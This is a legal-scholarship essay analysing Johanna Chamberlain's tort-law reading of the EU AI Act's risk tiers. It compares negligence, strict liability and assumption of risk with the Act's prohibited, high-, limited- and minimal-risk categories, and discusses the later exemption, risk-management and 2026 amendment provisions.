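# Johanna Chamberlain's tort-law reading of the EU AI Act's risk-based approach

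## The article and how tort law weighs risk

Tort law decides when someone who causes harm outside a contract must pay compensation. It usually applies after the harm has happened. The European Union's AI Act aims to prevent harm by banning some AI systems and attaching conditions to others, with stricter conditions for higher risks. Johanna Chamberlain's *The Risk-Based Approach of the European Union's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2022) compares the two. It focuses on the draft AI Act that the European Commission put forward in 2021, COM(2021) 206 (the 2021 proposal), three years before the EU adopted the Act. The draft contained no rules on compensation, so Chamberlain also discusses separate EU plans for liability, especially a 2020 resolution of the European Parliament.

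The article appears on pages 1 to 13 of the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, volume 14, issue 1. The online version came out on 5 December 2022 and the print issue in March 2023. Chamberlain was then a postdoctoral researcher in commercial law at Uppsala University in Sweden, working on a project called "AI and the Financial Markets: Accountability and Risk Management with Legal Tools". The article says little about finance. In the abstract, Chamberlain asks how tort law can help people understand the EU's risk-based approach to AI. Chamberlain writes that it would be "unrealistic to provide solutions" while the rules are still changing, and presents many of the article's points as open questions.

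The article's premise is that "risk is not a legal concept". This probably means that lawyers have no settled definition of risk that they could carry from one statute to the next, since Chamberlain goes on to identify three places where risk plays a role in tort law. In *Defining Risk and Promoting Trust in AI Systems*, Chamberlain and Kotsios make a weaker claim, that risk and trust are "not necessarily legal concepts; at least not in a narrow sense". The article lists that chapter as forthcoming in 2023, but it appeared in 2025 in Bergström and Mitsilegas's collection *EU Law in the Digital Age*. The chapter relies on the distinction between risk and uncertainty, which usually depends on whether anyone can assign probabilities to what might happen. The distinction also matters for tort law, because a court needs at least a rough idea of the probabilities to weigh a risk.

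Chamberlain's doctoral thesis and first book, *Integritet och skadestånd* (2020), is about how tort law can protect privacy in the digital age. Swedish law has no general clause on privacy, partly because scholars and legislators have found the idea too vague to regulate. Chamberlain worked without a definition, reading Swedish damages cases with the help of "contextual integrity", a theory concerned with whether information flows in a way that suits the setting. In Uppsala University's *Johanna Chamberlain receives 2024 Stig Strömholm Prize* (2024), an interview about an award for the thesis and later research, she says that law "always evolves in a social and cultural context". Her article on AI treats risk much as the thesis treated privacy, examining how courts use the idea in particular situations rather than defining it.

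Chamberlain considers insurance law before turning to tort law. An insurance contract names the risks it covers, such as fire, water damage or burglary, and often narrows them further. A policy may, for example, exclude a burglary in which the thief did not have to force a way in. Statisticians work out the price. Chamberlain moves on because contracts this specific yield no general way of reasoning about risk, whereas courts in tort cases have to reason about risks that nobody wrote down beforehand. Insurance is more like the AI Act, however, because both sort risks into categories in advance. Choosing tort law therefore gives her a sharper contrast with the Act but a less close comparison.

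### Negligence

Under fault-based liability, a person pays only if he or she took less care than the situation required. Lawyers call that lack of care negligence. Chamberlain describes a test in two parts, common in Swedish law. The court begins with an inventory of four things:

1. the risk that damage would occur;
2. how extensive the damage could be;
3. what else the person could have done;
4. whether the person was able to realise all this, in the sense of being aware of it.

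In the second part, the court weighs how likely and how serious the harm was against how easily the person could have avoided it and whether they could have known this. A person is negligent if they could see that serious harm was likely and that there was an easy alternative.

Chamberlain gives the example of somebody kicking a ball in a park, and asks whether there was a risk of hitting a person outside the game. She gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that on a sunny afternoon the ball has a 1 in 50 chance of hitting a passer-by, and that the typical injury costs 10,000 kronor. The expected harm is then 10,000 divided by 50, or 200 kronor. The players could remove the risk by moving to the far end of the lawn, a nuisance worth perhaps 50 kronor to them. If they stay and somebody gets hurt, they look negligent, because 50 kronor of trouble would have prevented 200 kronor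 of expected harm. On a rainy day with hardly anyone about, the chance drops to 1 in 1,000 and the expected harm to 10 kronor, so staying looks reasonable. If there is a row of prams beside the lawn that day and a hit might cost 100,000 kronor, the expected harm rises to 100 kronor, and the players should move.

The fourth item is harder to express as a number. If a hedge hid the path and the players could not have known that people walked there, the expected harm on the sunny afternoon would still be 200 kronor, but it would be much harder to blame the players.

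Multiplying the chance of harm by its cost is an economist's version of the test. Chamberlain remarks in a footnote that the legal weighing can be "translated" into cost–benefit analysis, but courts seldom work this way. In *Strict Liability for Dangerous Activities in Nordic Tort Law* (2019), Thomas Wilhelmsson quotes the legal scholar Anthony Ogus, who observed that judges weigh such things "in a broad, impressionistic manner" and that nobody expects them to put numbers on costs and benefits. Judges also depend on the two parties for their information.

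Chamberlain concludes from the test that much depends on the circumstances. She gives two more examples, a cat that wanders into a neighbour's home and soils the carpet, and a sawn-off branch that crushes a bicycle. In each, a small change in the facts can change the answer, as it did with the rain and the prams. She concedes that "certain objective standards" limit this, but the point deserves more discussion than she gives it. A driver who breaks the speed limit will have trouble using an empty road as a defence, because the legislator has already settled part of what careful driving means.

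### Strict liability

Strict liability is liability for harm from a risky activity or thing, whether or not anyone was careless. Chamberlain writes that it has traditionally applied to industries, various forms of transport, military shooting exercises and dogs.

The Swedish rule on dogs is in section 19 of the act on the supervision of dogs and cats, most recently amended in Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2007:1150) om tillsyn över hundar och katter* (2022). A dog's owner or keeper must pay for damage the dog causes, even if they were not at fault, and may then recover the money from whoever was. Section 1 requires people to supervise both dogs and cats so as to prevent damage, but section 19 covers only dogs. A neighbour whose carpet was soiled by a cat therefore has to show that the cat's owner was negligent, while a neighbour whose carpet was soiled by a dog only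 has to show that the dog did it.

Wilhelmsson, who traces the distinction between dogs and cats to a Swedish act of 1943, cites it as an example of legislation that is "too casuistic", or too closely tied to particular cases. Chamberlain thinks the distinction makes sense because dogs can do more damage than cats and their owners can train and control them, while she doubts that anyone can control a cat. On this view, strict liability is appropriate where the danger is considerable and someone can control it.

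Chamberlain writes that under strict liability the victim need not prove wrongdoing "or the causal link between wrongdoing and the loss suffered". That link drops out because strict liability does not require wrongdoing, but the victim must normally still prove that the activity or thing caused the harm, as under the Swedish rule on damage "caused by a dog". A few legal systems ease this burden too. Croatian law, for example, presumes that damage connected with a dangerous thing came from that thing unless the defendant proves otherwise. Elsewhere, a victim who cannot identify whose dog it was gets no compensation from any owner. For technologies whose workings are hard to trace, proving what caused the harm may be harder than proving wrongdoing.

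Chamberlain gives several reasons for strict liability. It spreads the cost of accidents, places responsibility on those with the most control and knowledge, and makes proof easier for victims. It also makes clear to people in dangerous work that they must take great care. But society wants some risky things done, and the companies that do them may withdraw if liability becomes too heavy. Deciding whether to impose strict liability on an activity therefore means considering both how risky it is and whether society can do without some of its suppliers. Chamberlain describes this as a balancing of risks and costs, as in negligence, but the parallel is only partial. A court in a negligence case weighs one person's conduct on one occasion, whereas strict liability rests on a judgment about a whole class of activity, which a dog owner cannot later reopen by showing that their own dog is well behaved.

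Courts as well as legislators can decide that an activity carries strict liability, so a company in a Nordic country may learn that its business does only after it has caused damage. Wilhelmsson distinguishes a list of activities, which mainly the legislator extends, from a broad principle about dangerous activities, which lets courts add new cases. Norwegian courts lean towards the broad principle and Danish courts keep to a few narrow cases, with Finland and Sweden in between. Swedish courts accepted strict liability for especially dangerous military exercises and for explosives in the 1920s, without a statute to rely on, and later extended it to burst water pipes and to a municipal kitchen that served food infected with salmonella. In 1997 the Finnish Supreme Court held a peat producer strictly liable for a fire, although it conceded that peat production was not a dangerous activity as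 such. The risk of a large fire was obvious, and the producer could do far more about it than the potential victims could.

Wilhelmsson also warns that the border between the two kinds of liability is blurred. Courts can set the standard of care so high that hardly anyone meets it, or the law can presume fault, so that defendants count as careless unless they prove otherwise. The Parliament's plan for AI also includes such a presumption.

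### Assumption of risk

Under the rule of assumption of risk, someone who knowingly accepts a risk of harm may receive less compensation, or none, if the harm occurs. Chamberlain gives the example of a football player, who accepts the knocks that come with the game "up to a certain level". She illustrates the limit with Swedish assault law, under which, she writes, a person can consent to assault of the lower degree but not of the standard degree.

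She relies on an ice hockey case, but the judgment is less categorical than her summary. In *Mål nr B 4888-17* (2018), Sweden's Supreme Court (Högsta domstolen) ruled on a player who had struck an opponent on the neck with his stick during a qualifying match in 2015. The court started from the line between minor and ordinary assault but called it only a rule of thumb. It added that consent can make even an ordinary assault lawful, depending on the circumstances, and that the limit may be higher in a voluntary sport such as boxing. The court still ruled against the player because his blow was forceful, had no direct connection with the play, and landed on or near an unprotected part of the body. His opponent also could not have seen it coming.

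The case was also a criminal one, about whether the blow was an offence rather than whether anyone owed compensation, so it supports a rule of tort law only by analogy. These limits don't weaken Chamberlain's larger point that the outcome depends on what the person accepted and whether the harm went beyond it. The judgment supports that point better than it supports the firm rule she draws from it.

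Chamberlain then wonders whether assumption of risk will "even be possible" for AI services in the EU, given what the 2021 proposal would prohibit or restrict. In the conclusion, she names negligence and strict liability as the two established ideas that help make sense of the AI Act's tiers. In a footnote, she describes assumption of risk as peripheral for now, though likely to grow in importance as AI rules and practices settle.

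### Before and after the harm

The 2021 proposal is usually described as sorting AI systems into four risk tiers (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal). It sorts them before any particular system has hurt anyone, while a court judging negligence looks back at one event with the facts in front of it. Chamberlain calls sorting systems in advance the "obvious challenge" and asks whether categories fixed this way can be fair when they leave out the individual factors that a negligence judgment depends on.

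Tort law and the AI Act can differ in whether they apply before or after harm, and in whether they consider a single case or a whole category. Negligence differs from the Act in both respects, while strict liability differs mainly in timing. A Swedish dog owner is liable for a bite because of a decision the legislator made about all dogs long before, although the liability arises only after the bite. Tort law has therefore long used the kind of fixed categories that trouble Chamberlain in the Act's tiers, at least where the legislator has drawn up the list. Her criticism of the Act relies on the comparison with negligence, but strict liability better explains why a legislator would want fixed categories.

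## The four risk tiers of the 2021 proposal compared with tort law

The four tiers come from a pyramid that the European Commission published on its website to explain its draft. The draft itself, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), names only three levels in its explanatory memorandum (unacceptable, high, and "low or minimal"), and of these labels only "high-risk" appears in the articles. Chamberlain compares the top two tiers of the pyramid with strict liability and the third with assumption of risk. She also argues that the legislator has weighed risks against benefits in every tier, much as a court does in a negligence case.

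### Unacceptable risk

Article 5 would have banned four practices:

1. using subliminal techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm;
2. exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group, due to age or disability, with the same likely result;
3. social scoring by public authorities, meaning that they rate people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personality and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did;
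4. "real-time" remote biometric identification by the police in public places, such as live facial recognition, with some exceptions.

A company that broke one of these bans risked a fine of up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

Chamberlain infers that the EU considers the prohibited AI practices riskier than handling electricity, running railways or blasting with dynamite, all of which commonly carry strict liability. The law lets a company blast rock if it pays for the damage, but the proposal would bar a public authority from running a social scoring scheme even if it compensated the people harmed, which seems to imply that social scoring is more dangerous.

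The inference is too quick, because a ban also depends on how useful the activity is. A society that needs tunnels may allow blasting and still forbid something less dangerous that it can do without. The proposal let the police use facial recognition to search for a missing child, prevent a terrorist attack or find someone suspected of a serious crime. A camera that scans everyone in a railway station intrudes on the passengers in the same way whether the police are looking for a lost child or a pickpocket, but the proposal allowed the first search and banned the second. Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), similarly argues that under such exceptions in the enacted Act, the risk remains excessive but the benefit justifies it.

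Even the permitted searches needed approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in urgent cases it could come afterwards. The judge or authority had to consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without the system, and how using it would affect everyone's rights. It is odd to find this in the tier that looks most rigid, because it resembles the weighing in a negligence case, except that it normally takes place before anyone acts.

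Chamberlain also concludes from the comparison with blasting that the law, which once dealt mainly with physical dangers, increasingly protects intangible values such as dignity and privacy. She lists rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights that the banned practices threaten, including human dignity, private life, data protection and non-discrimination. The shift to intangible values fits the bans on social scoring and facial recognition well, but it fits the first two bans less well, because they applied only where physical or psychological harm was likely. Neither of those two would have covered a system that manipulated people into emptying their bank accounts without such harm.

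Chamberlain worries about gaps in the proposal's Article 5. It was a closed list of banned practices, and she asks whether harmful practices that were new or unspecified could escape it. She contrasts it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which prohibits processing personal data unless one of its listed conditions is met, whereas Article 5 banned only the practices it named. A private company could have run its own social scoring scheme, because the ban covered only public authorities and those acting for them. A shopping centre could have scanned its customers' faces without breaching Article 5, because the ban on such scanning concerned law enforcement.

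Other EU laws may still cover practices that Article 5 does not ban, however. The GDPR would still have applied to the shopping centre, and the European Commission expected data protection, consumer and digital-services law to deal with other ways of manipulating adults. Gasiola, who cites Chamberlain on the gaps, points out that only new legislation can extend the list of bans. He also sees an advantage in banning practices rather than technologies, because the bans can then cover manipulative systems invented after the law was drafted.

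### High risk

Most of the proposal, Articles 6 to 51, concerned high-risk systems. A system could fall into this tier in two ways. The first involved products that EU safety law already regulated, such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system was high-risk if it was such a product, or a safety component of one, and the law required an outside body to check the product before sale. The second was to have a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications. The listed uses fell into eight areas, including education, employment, policing, border control and the courts.

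The provider, the company that develops the system and places it on the market, had to manage its risks throughout its life, train it on suitable data, document how it worked and make sure people could oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider had to put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it met the requirements. The provider then attached the CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical goods (Article 49). Systems listed in Annex III also had to go into a public EU database (Articles 51 and 60). After the sale, the provider had to monitor the system and report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them.

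Chamberlain says that high-risk systems, unlike the banned ones, "only" threaten the Union's values and do not in themselves violate them. Their benefits justify allowing them, with restrictions. She finds the same reasoning behind strict liability, which lets people carry on dangerous activities that society needs.

The reasoning is similar, but the two sets of rules work differently. Suppose one company uses a recruitment tool on 10,000 applicants and another uses an equally good tool on a million. If both were strictly liable for wrongful rejections, the second company could expect to pay about a hundred times as much compensation, so it would have a strong reason to improve the tool or use it less. Under the proposal, both tools would go through the same assessment, and the cost of passing it would hardly depend on the number of applicants.

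Strict liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the person who is liable. A dog owner can train the dog, muzzle it or accept the risk. The proposal prescribed the precautions for high-risk systems, as a speed limit does for drivers. Its high-risk requirements therefore have much in common with the standard of care in negligence, even though the argument for them resembles the argument for strict liability.

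#### Did anyone weigh the benefits?

Chamberlain's analogy assumes that the legislator weighed the benefits of high-risk systems against their dangers. The proposal's text only partly supports this. Article 7 allowed the Commission to add new uses to Annex III, within its eight areas, if they were at least as risky as those already listed. Risk meant the severity and probability of harm, which are the first two factors in a negligence assessment. The Commission also had to consider how many people a system could affect, whether they could opt out, how vulnerable they were and whether the outcome was easy to reverse. Benefits are not among the criteria, unless the system's "intended purpose" is read to include them.

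Scholars also disagree about whether the enacted Act weighs benefits against risks. Ebers (2024) criticises it for lacking a risk-benefit analysis. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that it does balance possible harm against the purposes of those who build and use a system, and against the burden of regulating them. Part of their evidence is that the Act allows some otherwise banned systems for especially valuable purposes. This is good evidence about the bans but weaker evidence about Annex III. Chamberlain may well be right that the drafters considered benefits when they drew up the tiers, but they did not write a matching test for the Commission to apply when extending Annex III.

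Article 7 also required the Commission to consider whether existing EU law offered effective redress against the risk, "with the exclusion of claims for damages". The fact that victims might be able to sue for compensation under EU law was therefore no reason to keep a use off the list. The drafters kept prevention and compensation separate here, although a tort lawyer might have expected them to be linked.

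#### Who approves a high-risk system?

According to Chamberlain, the CE mark would show that a high-risk system meets the requirements and that "the competent public authority" has approved it. The second part is wrong for most systems on the Annex III list. Article 43 of the proposal divided up the checking like this:

| System | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Usually a notified body, an independent organisation that the national authorities designate |
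| Biometric identification | The provider, if it has followed official technical standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Banks' credit-scoring systems | Part of the procedure for supervising banks |
| Everything else on the Annex III list | The provider |

A public authority, the market surveillance authority, took the place of the notified body if the police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution were going to use a biometric system. But providers of biometric systems could avoid an outside check if they had followed the standards. Recital 64 of the proposal gives a different impression, since it describes remote biometric identification as the one exception to self-assessment.

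The European Commission said it wanted to limit outside checks, at least at first, because professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with the risks of stand-alone AI. Article 43 would have let the Commission require such checks for more systems later. The mistake matters because the CE mark on a recruitment tool would have been the provider's own statement that the tool met the requirements. A court deciding whether the provider had been careless would have less reason to rely on that statement than on an inspector's approval.

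### Limited risk

Article 52 required disclosure in three situations. Providers of AI systems that interact with people had to make sure those people knew they were dealing with AI, unless it was obvious. Anyone using a system to read emotions, or to sort people into categories by their biometric data, had to tell the people exposed to it. Anyone using AI to make a "deep fake", an image, recording or video that falsely appears authentic, had to disclose that it was artificial. The article made exceptions for fighting crime and, with deep fakes, for free expression and the arts. The duties on users did not apply to personal, non-professional activity, so a teenager who made a deep fake of a classmate for fun had no duty to label it.

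Chamberlain sees the main danger in this tier as deception, which could also make consumers lose trust in new technology. She writes that the risks are moderate enough that making users aware of them is sufficient, and that this "could open up a discussion" about assumption of risk. Someone who knows they are talking to a machine and continues has perhaps accepted the risks.

How far this works depends on what the person learns from the notice. Viewers of a labelled deep fake know that the video is artificial, which removes most of the danger of being fooled. They may not know what was changed or why, so it is hard to say what further risk they have accepted. The person shown in the video has accepted no risk and may suffer most. With emotion recognition, the notice goes to the person at risk but leaves the risk in place. A shopper who sees the sign can leave, but an employee may have to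 stay, and neither learns from it how often the system is wrong or what happens to the results. An ice hockey player knows the game and chooses to play it, whereas Article 52 guaranteed people much less knowledge and did not guarantee them a choice.

There is also some doubt about whether this tier exists. Under Article 52(4), the transparency duties applied on top of the high-risk requirements. A chatbot that interviewed and scored job applicants would have been high-risk, and its provider would also have had to make sure applicants knew it was a chatbot. Gasiola therefore argues that "limited risk" in the enacted Act is a set of duties that apply alongside the tiers, not a tier of its own. Gasiola and colleagues leave it out and so count three levels. If they are right, assumption of risk is not tied to one tier and could come up wherever someone receives a notice, including in disputes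 about high-risk systems, where the harm may be far from moderate.

### Minimal risk

Everything else fell into the bottom tier, which Chamberlain describes as outside the scope of the regulation. Her examples are spam filters, computer games, chatbots and customer service systems. But chatbots belong in the tier above, because Article 52 covered systems that interact with people, as she notes when describing that tier. The memorandum also cites chatbots as an example of where transparency duties would apply. Pingen's (2021) summary of the proposal also puts chatbots under limited risk and spam filters under minimal risk.

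Her grouping isn't unusual, though. *Risk levels*, a web page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also lists customer service chatbots with spam filters and games as applications without particular risks. But it adds that such applications face either no rules or minimal ones "such as transparency obligations", a qualification missing from Chamberlain's list. Without it, the discussion of assumption of risk leaves out chatbots, the most familiar example of a person knowingly dealing with AI.

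For systems in the minimal-risk tier, Article 69 only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct. Chamberlain thinks that practices such as human oversight and documentation could gradually spread to them from the regulated systems. But she doubts that these systems will stay harmless, and asks who can guarantee that nobody will ever use the data from a video game or a spam filter illicitly, for example to profile people. She concludes that the categories need constant monitoring and adjustment.

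The proposal already dealt with part of this problem. It classified systems by their purpose, so a system that used gaming data to rate people's creditworthiness would generally have been high-risk, wherever the data came from. The GDPR would also have applied to the profiling. Harmful uses that appear on no list are harder to deal with. Gasiola finds no way in the enacted Act to move a system with such a use into a higher tier and calls this "a significant loophole".

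Gasiola and colleagues call the law's approach to minimal-risk systems "risk acceptance". In tort law, the person who accepts a risk is the one who may get hurt, but with these systems the legislator accepts the risk on behalf of everyone, including people who have never heard of the system.

The authorities could still act against systems whose risks the proposal accepted. Under Articles 65 and 67, they could investigate any AI system that presented a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and could order its withdrawal even if it complied with every rule. But they would have had difficulty finding out about such systems outside the high-risk tier, because the duties to register a system, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents applied only in that tier. Reports of a harmful game or spam filter would probably have had to come from the people it harmed.

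## Whether risk can be fixed in advance, and what the enacted Act does

Chamberlain's main objection to the tiers is that it may be impossible to judge risk fairly in advance. She finds that risk in negligence cases depends on the circumstances, so a judgment about a whole class of systems will be wrong about some of them. People also perceive risk differently. One job applicant may be relieved that software reads her application instead of a tired recruiter, while another finds it degrading, and a single ranking of risks can't satisfy both.

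### Chamberlain's answer

Chamberlain replies that nobody could describe every risk that AI poses to every person, even in an insurance contract, because most of the risks are still unknown. She concludes that "standardisation is necessary". She considers an alternative, a general rule that anyone who causes harm by using AI "without sufficient care" must pay for it. Users would decide for themselves what sufficient care meant, some would experiment, and courts could step in only after damage of unknown extent has occurred. Chamberlain finds such a rule reasonable for pure accidents, such as smashing a vase. She argues that the law can act earlier with AI because one element is known in every case, namely that somebody is using an AI system.

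This is a good argument for acting before harm occurs, but a weaker one for fixed categories. If the risks are unknown, the legislator will also struggle to put systems in the right category. It could instead impose a general duty in advance, as EU product safety law does by requiring companies to sell only safe products. Spam filters also have the "known element", but the 2021 proposal left them unregulated. Chamberlain makes a better argument for categories earlier in her article, where she says businesses need to be able to predict whether the law will regulate their systems heavily or not at all.

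Chamberlain's other defence is that every tier rests on a weighing of benefits, such as efficiency and faster services, against the risks that the systems "typically entail". This may justify a tier for the typical system in it, but not for a system that is much safer or more dangerous than the rest. It also doesn't resolve the difficulty about perception. Tort law doesn't either, since a court asks what a careful person would have done, not how risky the situation felt to the defendant. Chamberlain ultimately defends the tiers on the condition that legislators keep monitoring and adapting them.

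### How a listed system can leave the high-risk tier

Unlike the 2021 proposal, the enacted Act defines risk. Under Article 3(2), risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which are the first two of the four negligence factors. The definition leaves out the other two, alternatives and awareness, but Article 9 contains something like them.

The Act does not explain how to combine probability and severity, or which event the probability refers to. Gasiola and colleagues show how much the assessed risk depends on this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1 applicant in 1,000 and handles 10,000 applicants a year. A provider could quote the probability of harm as 0.1%, which is the figure for each applicant, or as more than 99.99%, which is the probability of at least one wrongful rejection over the year (1 − 0.999^10,000, if the errors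 are independent).

Multiplying the probability of harm by its severity treats a one-in-a-million chance of a €1 million loss the same as the certain loss of one euro. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which starts with how serious the harm could be and considers probability only if that harm is serious enough. They regard the list of high-risk uses in Annex III as the first step and Article 6(3) as the second.

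Article 6(3), which was not in the 2021 proposal, lets a system on that list escape the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It describes four kinds of system that may qualify:

1. one that performs a narrow procedural task;
2. one that improves the result of something a person has already done;
3. one that detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
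4. one that does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work.

Article 6(3) is the Act's most direct way of dealing with untypical systems, but it works mainly by creating smaller categories. Its four conditions concern the kind of task a system performs, and none mentions how often the system goes wrong. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) require a provider to show that its system meets at least one of these conditions. Article 6(3) can also only exempt listed systems, so it does not close the loophole that Gasiola found for harmful systems missing from the list.

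#### Two hiring tools

Recruitment is on the Annex III list. Suppose one company sells a tool that only converts CVs into a standard layout, and another sells a tool that profiles and ranks applicants.

The first tool can probably qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3). ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary of the draft, gives reorganising information as an example of work that can qualify, as long as the system does not assess the particular case. The second tool cannot qualify because it profiles people. Another law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, reports that the draft treats tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk.

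The seller of the ranking tool might point out that a recruiter always makes the final decision. According to the European Commission, a provider cannot exempt a system just by requiring human involvement, because that does not change the system's purpose. High-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. The seller might also split the product into a harmless module that sorts the CVs and another that ranks the applicants. The draft treats the two modules as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. A formatting tool stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially affect the ranking.

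These distinctions are sensible for typical tools but can fail for unusual ones. Suppose the formatting tool drops a qualification from 1 CV in 200, and half of the affected applicants lose an interview as a result. Among 10,000 applicants, that is 25 people. If the ranking tool wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000, it harms 10. A court judging negligence would want to know these figures. They would also be relevant to whether the formatting tool poses a "significant risk", but its provider assesses this before sale, based on what the tool is meant to do, and may not know about the fault then.

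### Who assesses the risk

Chamberlain asks who should assess the risk of an AI system, since the assessment may depend on whether the assessor has an interest in the result. She writes that notified bodies are "supposedly" there to prevent such conflicts of interest. These bodies could have done only a little to prevent them. The 2021 proposal let most providers of listed systems do without a notified body, and a notified body checks whether a high-risk system meets the requirements only after somebody has decided that the system is high-risk.

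Under Article 6(3), the provider makes that decision. It must document its assessment before selling the system, show it to the national authorities if they ask, and register the system in the EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the registration requirement but reduced the information providers must submit. Under Article 80, the authorities can re-examine a system they suspect is high-risk, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

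Gasiola and colleagues warn that such self-assessment invites "risk hacking", in which providers choose whichever method of measuring risk suits them. For example, a provider could collect little data on its tool's results and then report no observed harm. If it estimates probability only from observed cases, its estimates of probability and risk will both be zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimating the probability under several interpretations, which would make a convenient choice easier to spot.

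The warning is plausible, but it is based on providers' incentives, because the rules do not apply until December 2027 and there is no record yet of how providers behave under them. It may also be more relevant to decisions within the high-risk tier than to whether a tool belongs there. The ranking tool's provider cannot escape the tier by choosing a flattering statistic, because the tool's profiling makes it high-risk. The provider would have to describe the tool as doing something else. Within the tier, providers must judge how much risk is acceptable, which gives them much more room to choose a convenient measure.

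### Does the Act weigh benefits against risks?

Ebers, who finds no real risk-benefit analysis in the Act, also objects in *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that it does not classify systems case by case. For example, even if the ranking tool halved the time needed to fill a job and found good candidates whom recruiters had overlooked, its provider could not use these benefits under Article 6 to leave the high-risk tier. The Computer & Communications Industry Association supported the research, though Ebers says the views are his own.

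Gasiola and colleagues divide the balancing they see in the Act into two steps. The first is to weigh harm against purpose, which gives the risk the system would pose without regulation. The second is to decide whether regulation would reduce that risk enough to justify the burden. The right tier is then the lowest one that reduces the risk to an acceptable level. On this reading, the law leaves spam filters alone because the burden of regulating them would outweigh the reduction in risk.

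The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Gasiola and colleagues mostly explain how the legislator arrived at the tiers, and Chamberlain is also describing that process when she says that each tier reflects a weighing of benefits and risks. Ebers objects to how a particular system is treated afterwards. A legislator can weigh the benefits of hiring tools in general and still give the provider of an unusually useful one no way to have its benefits counted in its classification. This is the same fairness problem that Chamberlain faces, and her answer about typical benefits does not solve it.

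### How much risk is acceptable

Individual circumstances matter more once a system is in the high-risk tier. Article 9 requires the provider to identify the known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and to take appropriate measures against them. The risk that remains, from each hazard and overall, must be "acceptable". Two providers in the same tier may therefore have to take different measures. The duty also reflects the other factors in a negligence assessment, since it depends on what the provider could foresee and do about the risks.

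The Act does not define "acceptable". Jan-Frederick Göhsl, a law professor at the University of Münster, addressed the question in a 2025 talk, *Risk Management under the AI Act*, and then in a 2026 article. He proposes an economic test in two steps. First, the provider keeps adding precautions as long as the next one costs less than the harm it prevents, counting any loss of the system's usefulness as a cost. Suppose the ranking tool's provider can run three tests for bias at €20,000 each. The first would prevent €100,000 of expected harm, the second €30,000 and the third €5,000. The provider should run only the first two. All three together would prevent €135,000 of expected harm for €60,000, but the third would add €20,000 in costs to prevent only €5,000 of that harm.

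In the second step, the provider compares the remaining risk with the benefit to society. The same remaining risk might then be acceptable in a medical device but not in a recreational boat. Göhsl accepts Ebers's point that the Act barely addresses the benefits of AI systems, but argues that its aim of supporting innovation allows providers to consider them in this step.

The wording gives this reading some support. The 2021 proposal required providers to identify all "known and foreseeable" risks and to design them out "as far as possible". The enacted Act added "reasonably" to the first duty, and Article 9(3) limits the whole article to risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce. But the second duty now applies as far as "technically feasible", and the third test for bias is feasible. Göhsl responds that this phrase only expresses a preference for solving problems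 at the design stage. He also reports that the final text left out an explicit reasonableness limit that the Parliament had proposed for the rule on acceptable risk. Article 9 can therefore be read as requiring cost–benefit analysis, but the text supports this more clearly for identifying risks than for deciding how far to reduce them.

Göhsl doubts that figures alone are enough, because providers cannot quantify every threat to fundamental rights and may choose the metrics that favour them ("metrics shopping"). He wants providers to use several measures and explain in writing how they made the trade-offs.

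Göhsl cites Chamberlain among those who think the final wording opened the way to cost–benefit analysis. Her article cannot support that, because it never discusses Article 9 and appeared in 2022, before the final text existed. It contains only the general comparison between the tiers and negligence, and the footnote on cost–benefit analysis. Göhsl and others applied these ideas to Article 9. Gasiola and colleagues cite her only on the minimal-risk tier, although their warning about risk hacking is directly relevant to her question about who should assess risk.

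Göhsl's article also raises a problem for Chamberlain's contrast between fixed categories and judgments made afterwards. People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how likely it was (hindsight bias). A court that learns that the ranking tool rejected hundreds of qualified women may find it hard to believe that nobody could have foreseen it. So judging a case with all the facts available is not always fairer than judging it in advance. Göhsl suggests borrowing from company law, where courts often ask only whether managers acted in good faith and on enough information. The analogy is a little uncomfortable, as he partly concedes, because company law protects managers who take risks with their own company, whereas job applicants never agreed to bear the provider's risks.

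### The 2026 amendments

The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Two companies selling identical ranking tools could therefore have different duties because one started selling in November 2027 and the other in January 2028.

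The amendments to Article 6 concern AI in regulated products and do not change the exemption in Article 6(3). AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would normally fall outside the definition, but it would count as a safety component if a fault in it could make the lift move with its doors open. A product also stays out of the high-risk tier if it needs a third-party check solely for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

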